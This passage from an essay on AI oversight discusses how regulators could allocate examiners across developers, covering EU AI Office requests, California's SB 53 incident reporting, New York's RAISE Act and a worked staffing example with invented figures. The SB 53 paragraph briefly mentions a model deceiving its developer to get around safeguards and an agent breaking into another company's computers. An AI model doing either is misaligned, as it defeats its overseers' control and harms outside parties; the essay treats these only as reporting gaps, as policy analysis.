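The checks are useful even though most will find nothing. They give the regulator an unbiased estimate of how often its low scores are wrong, and they give low-ranked companies a reason to stay careful. They also offer some political protection. Black and Baldwin observe that a regulator's reputation suffers most when something goes wrong at a firm it had openly decided to leave alone.

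None of these methods would ensure that officials spend time on severe risks that produce no audits, reports or complaints. Reserving a share of effort for them, as discussed earlier for extreme risks, could do that. The FSA's minimum staffing applied to firms, but an AI office would also need minimums for risks. Otherwise, six well-staffed teams could spend all their time on cyberattacks, because the evidence on them is better, and none on biological weapons.

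### What regulators have done so far

The EU has been the most active. In its August requests for information, the AI Office asked far more companies about missing summaries of training data than about safety and security. That doesn't show the Office got its priorities wrong, since a standard letter takes much less time than examining a developer's security, and nobody outside the Office knows how it divided its hours. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents are closer to using incidents as triggers.

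How politicians judge the Office could affect what it does next. Black and Baldwin report that Britain's Health and Safety Executive could move towards risk-based inspection only after its sponsoring department stopped using the number of inspections as a main measure of performance. If members of the European Parliament judge the Office by the number of requests and fines, it will have one more reason to pursue missing documents rather than spend six months on a developer's test environment and perhaps find nothing to punish.

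California relies on reporting. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office's annual public summaries start in 2027 and will be anonymized, so outsiders won't be able to use them to compare companies.

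The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. There is an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, which can count without injuring anyone if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. A regulator needs to hear about near misses like this to spot problems early.

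New York is building something closer to a supervisor. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers, which will register through a portal. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience following individual firms over many years. But it will have to find people who understand AI, and it has no record yet of deciding which AI developers should get more attention.

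### Two ways to use the same staff

A hypothetical regulator has 12 examiners, in three teams of four, and oversees three developers. The large developer has the most capable models, strong safeguards and managers who resist advice. The medium-sized one gives agents an open internet connection during tests, which is dangerous but easy to fix. The small one keeps its model's weights on a poorly protected server. The table gives invented estimates of how much risk each additional team would remove in a year.

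| Developer | Risk at the start | Removed by first team | Removed by second team | Removed by third team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium-sized | 60 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Small | 30 | 15 | 5 | 2 |

If the office always goes where the risk is highest, all three teams go to the large developer, because even after two teams have finished it still has 84 units of risk. Together they remove 20 units. If the office looks for the largest reduction, it sends one team to each developer and removes

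10 + 24 + 15 = 49 units.

The second allocation achieves more than twice as much with the same people. It still includes a team at the large developer, because the first team there achieves more than a second team would anywhere else.

The result depends on the estimates for the large developer, which are the hardest to make. If all three were too low by the same factor, that factor would have to exceed six before sending every team there was the best choice. An experienced examiner is unlikely to be that far off about software faults and stolen passwords. For catastrophes, a factor of six is a modest error, since informed groups have differed by a factor of 250 about the chance of extinction. Expected reduction can therefore guide most of an office's work, but it is a poor reason to leave the most capable developer unwatched.

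A minimum team for that developer would protect the office against surprises there at a fairly small loss. Suppose officials thought the first team there would remove only 4 units instead of 10. If they followed the estimates strictly, they would send that team to the medium-sized developer, where it would remove 8, and the office's total would be 47. Keeping the team at the large developer would lower the total to 43, a loss of about 9%. In return, the office would have four people who knew the company well when something went wrong there, and who could judge after a year whether the estimate of 4 was roughly right.
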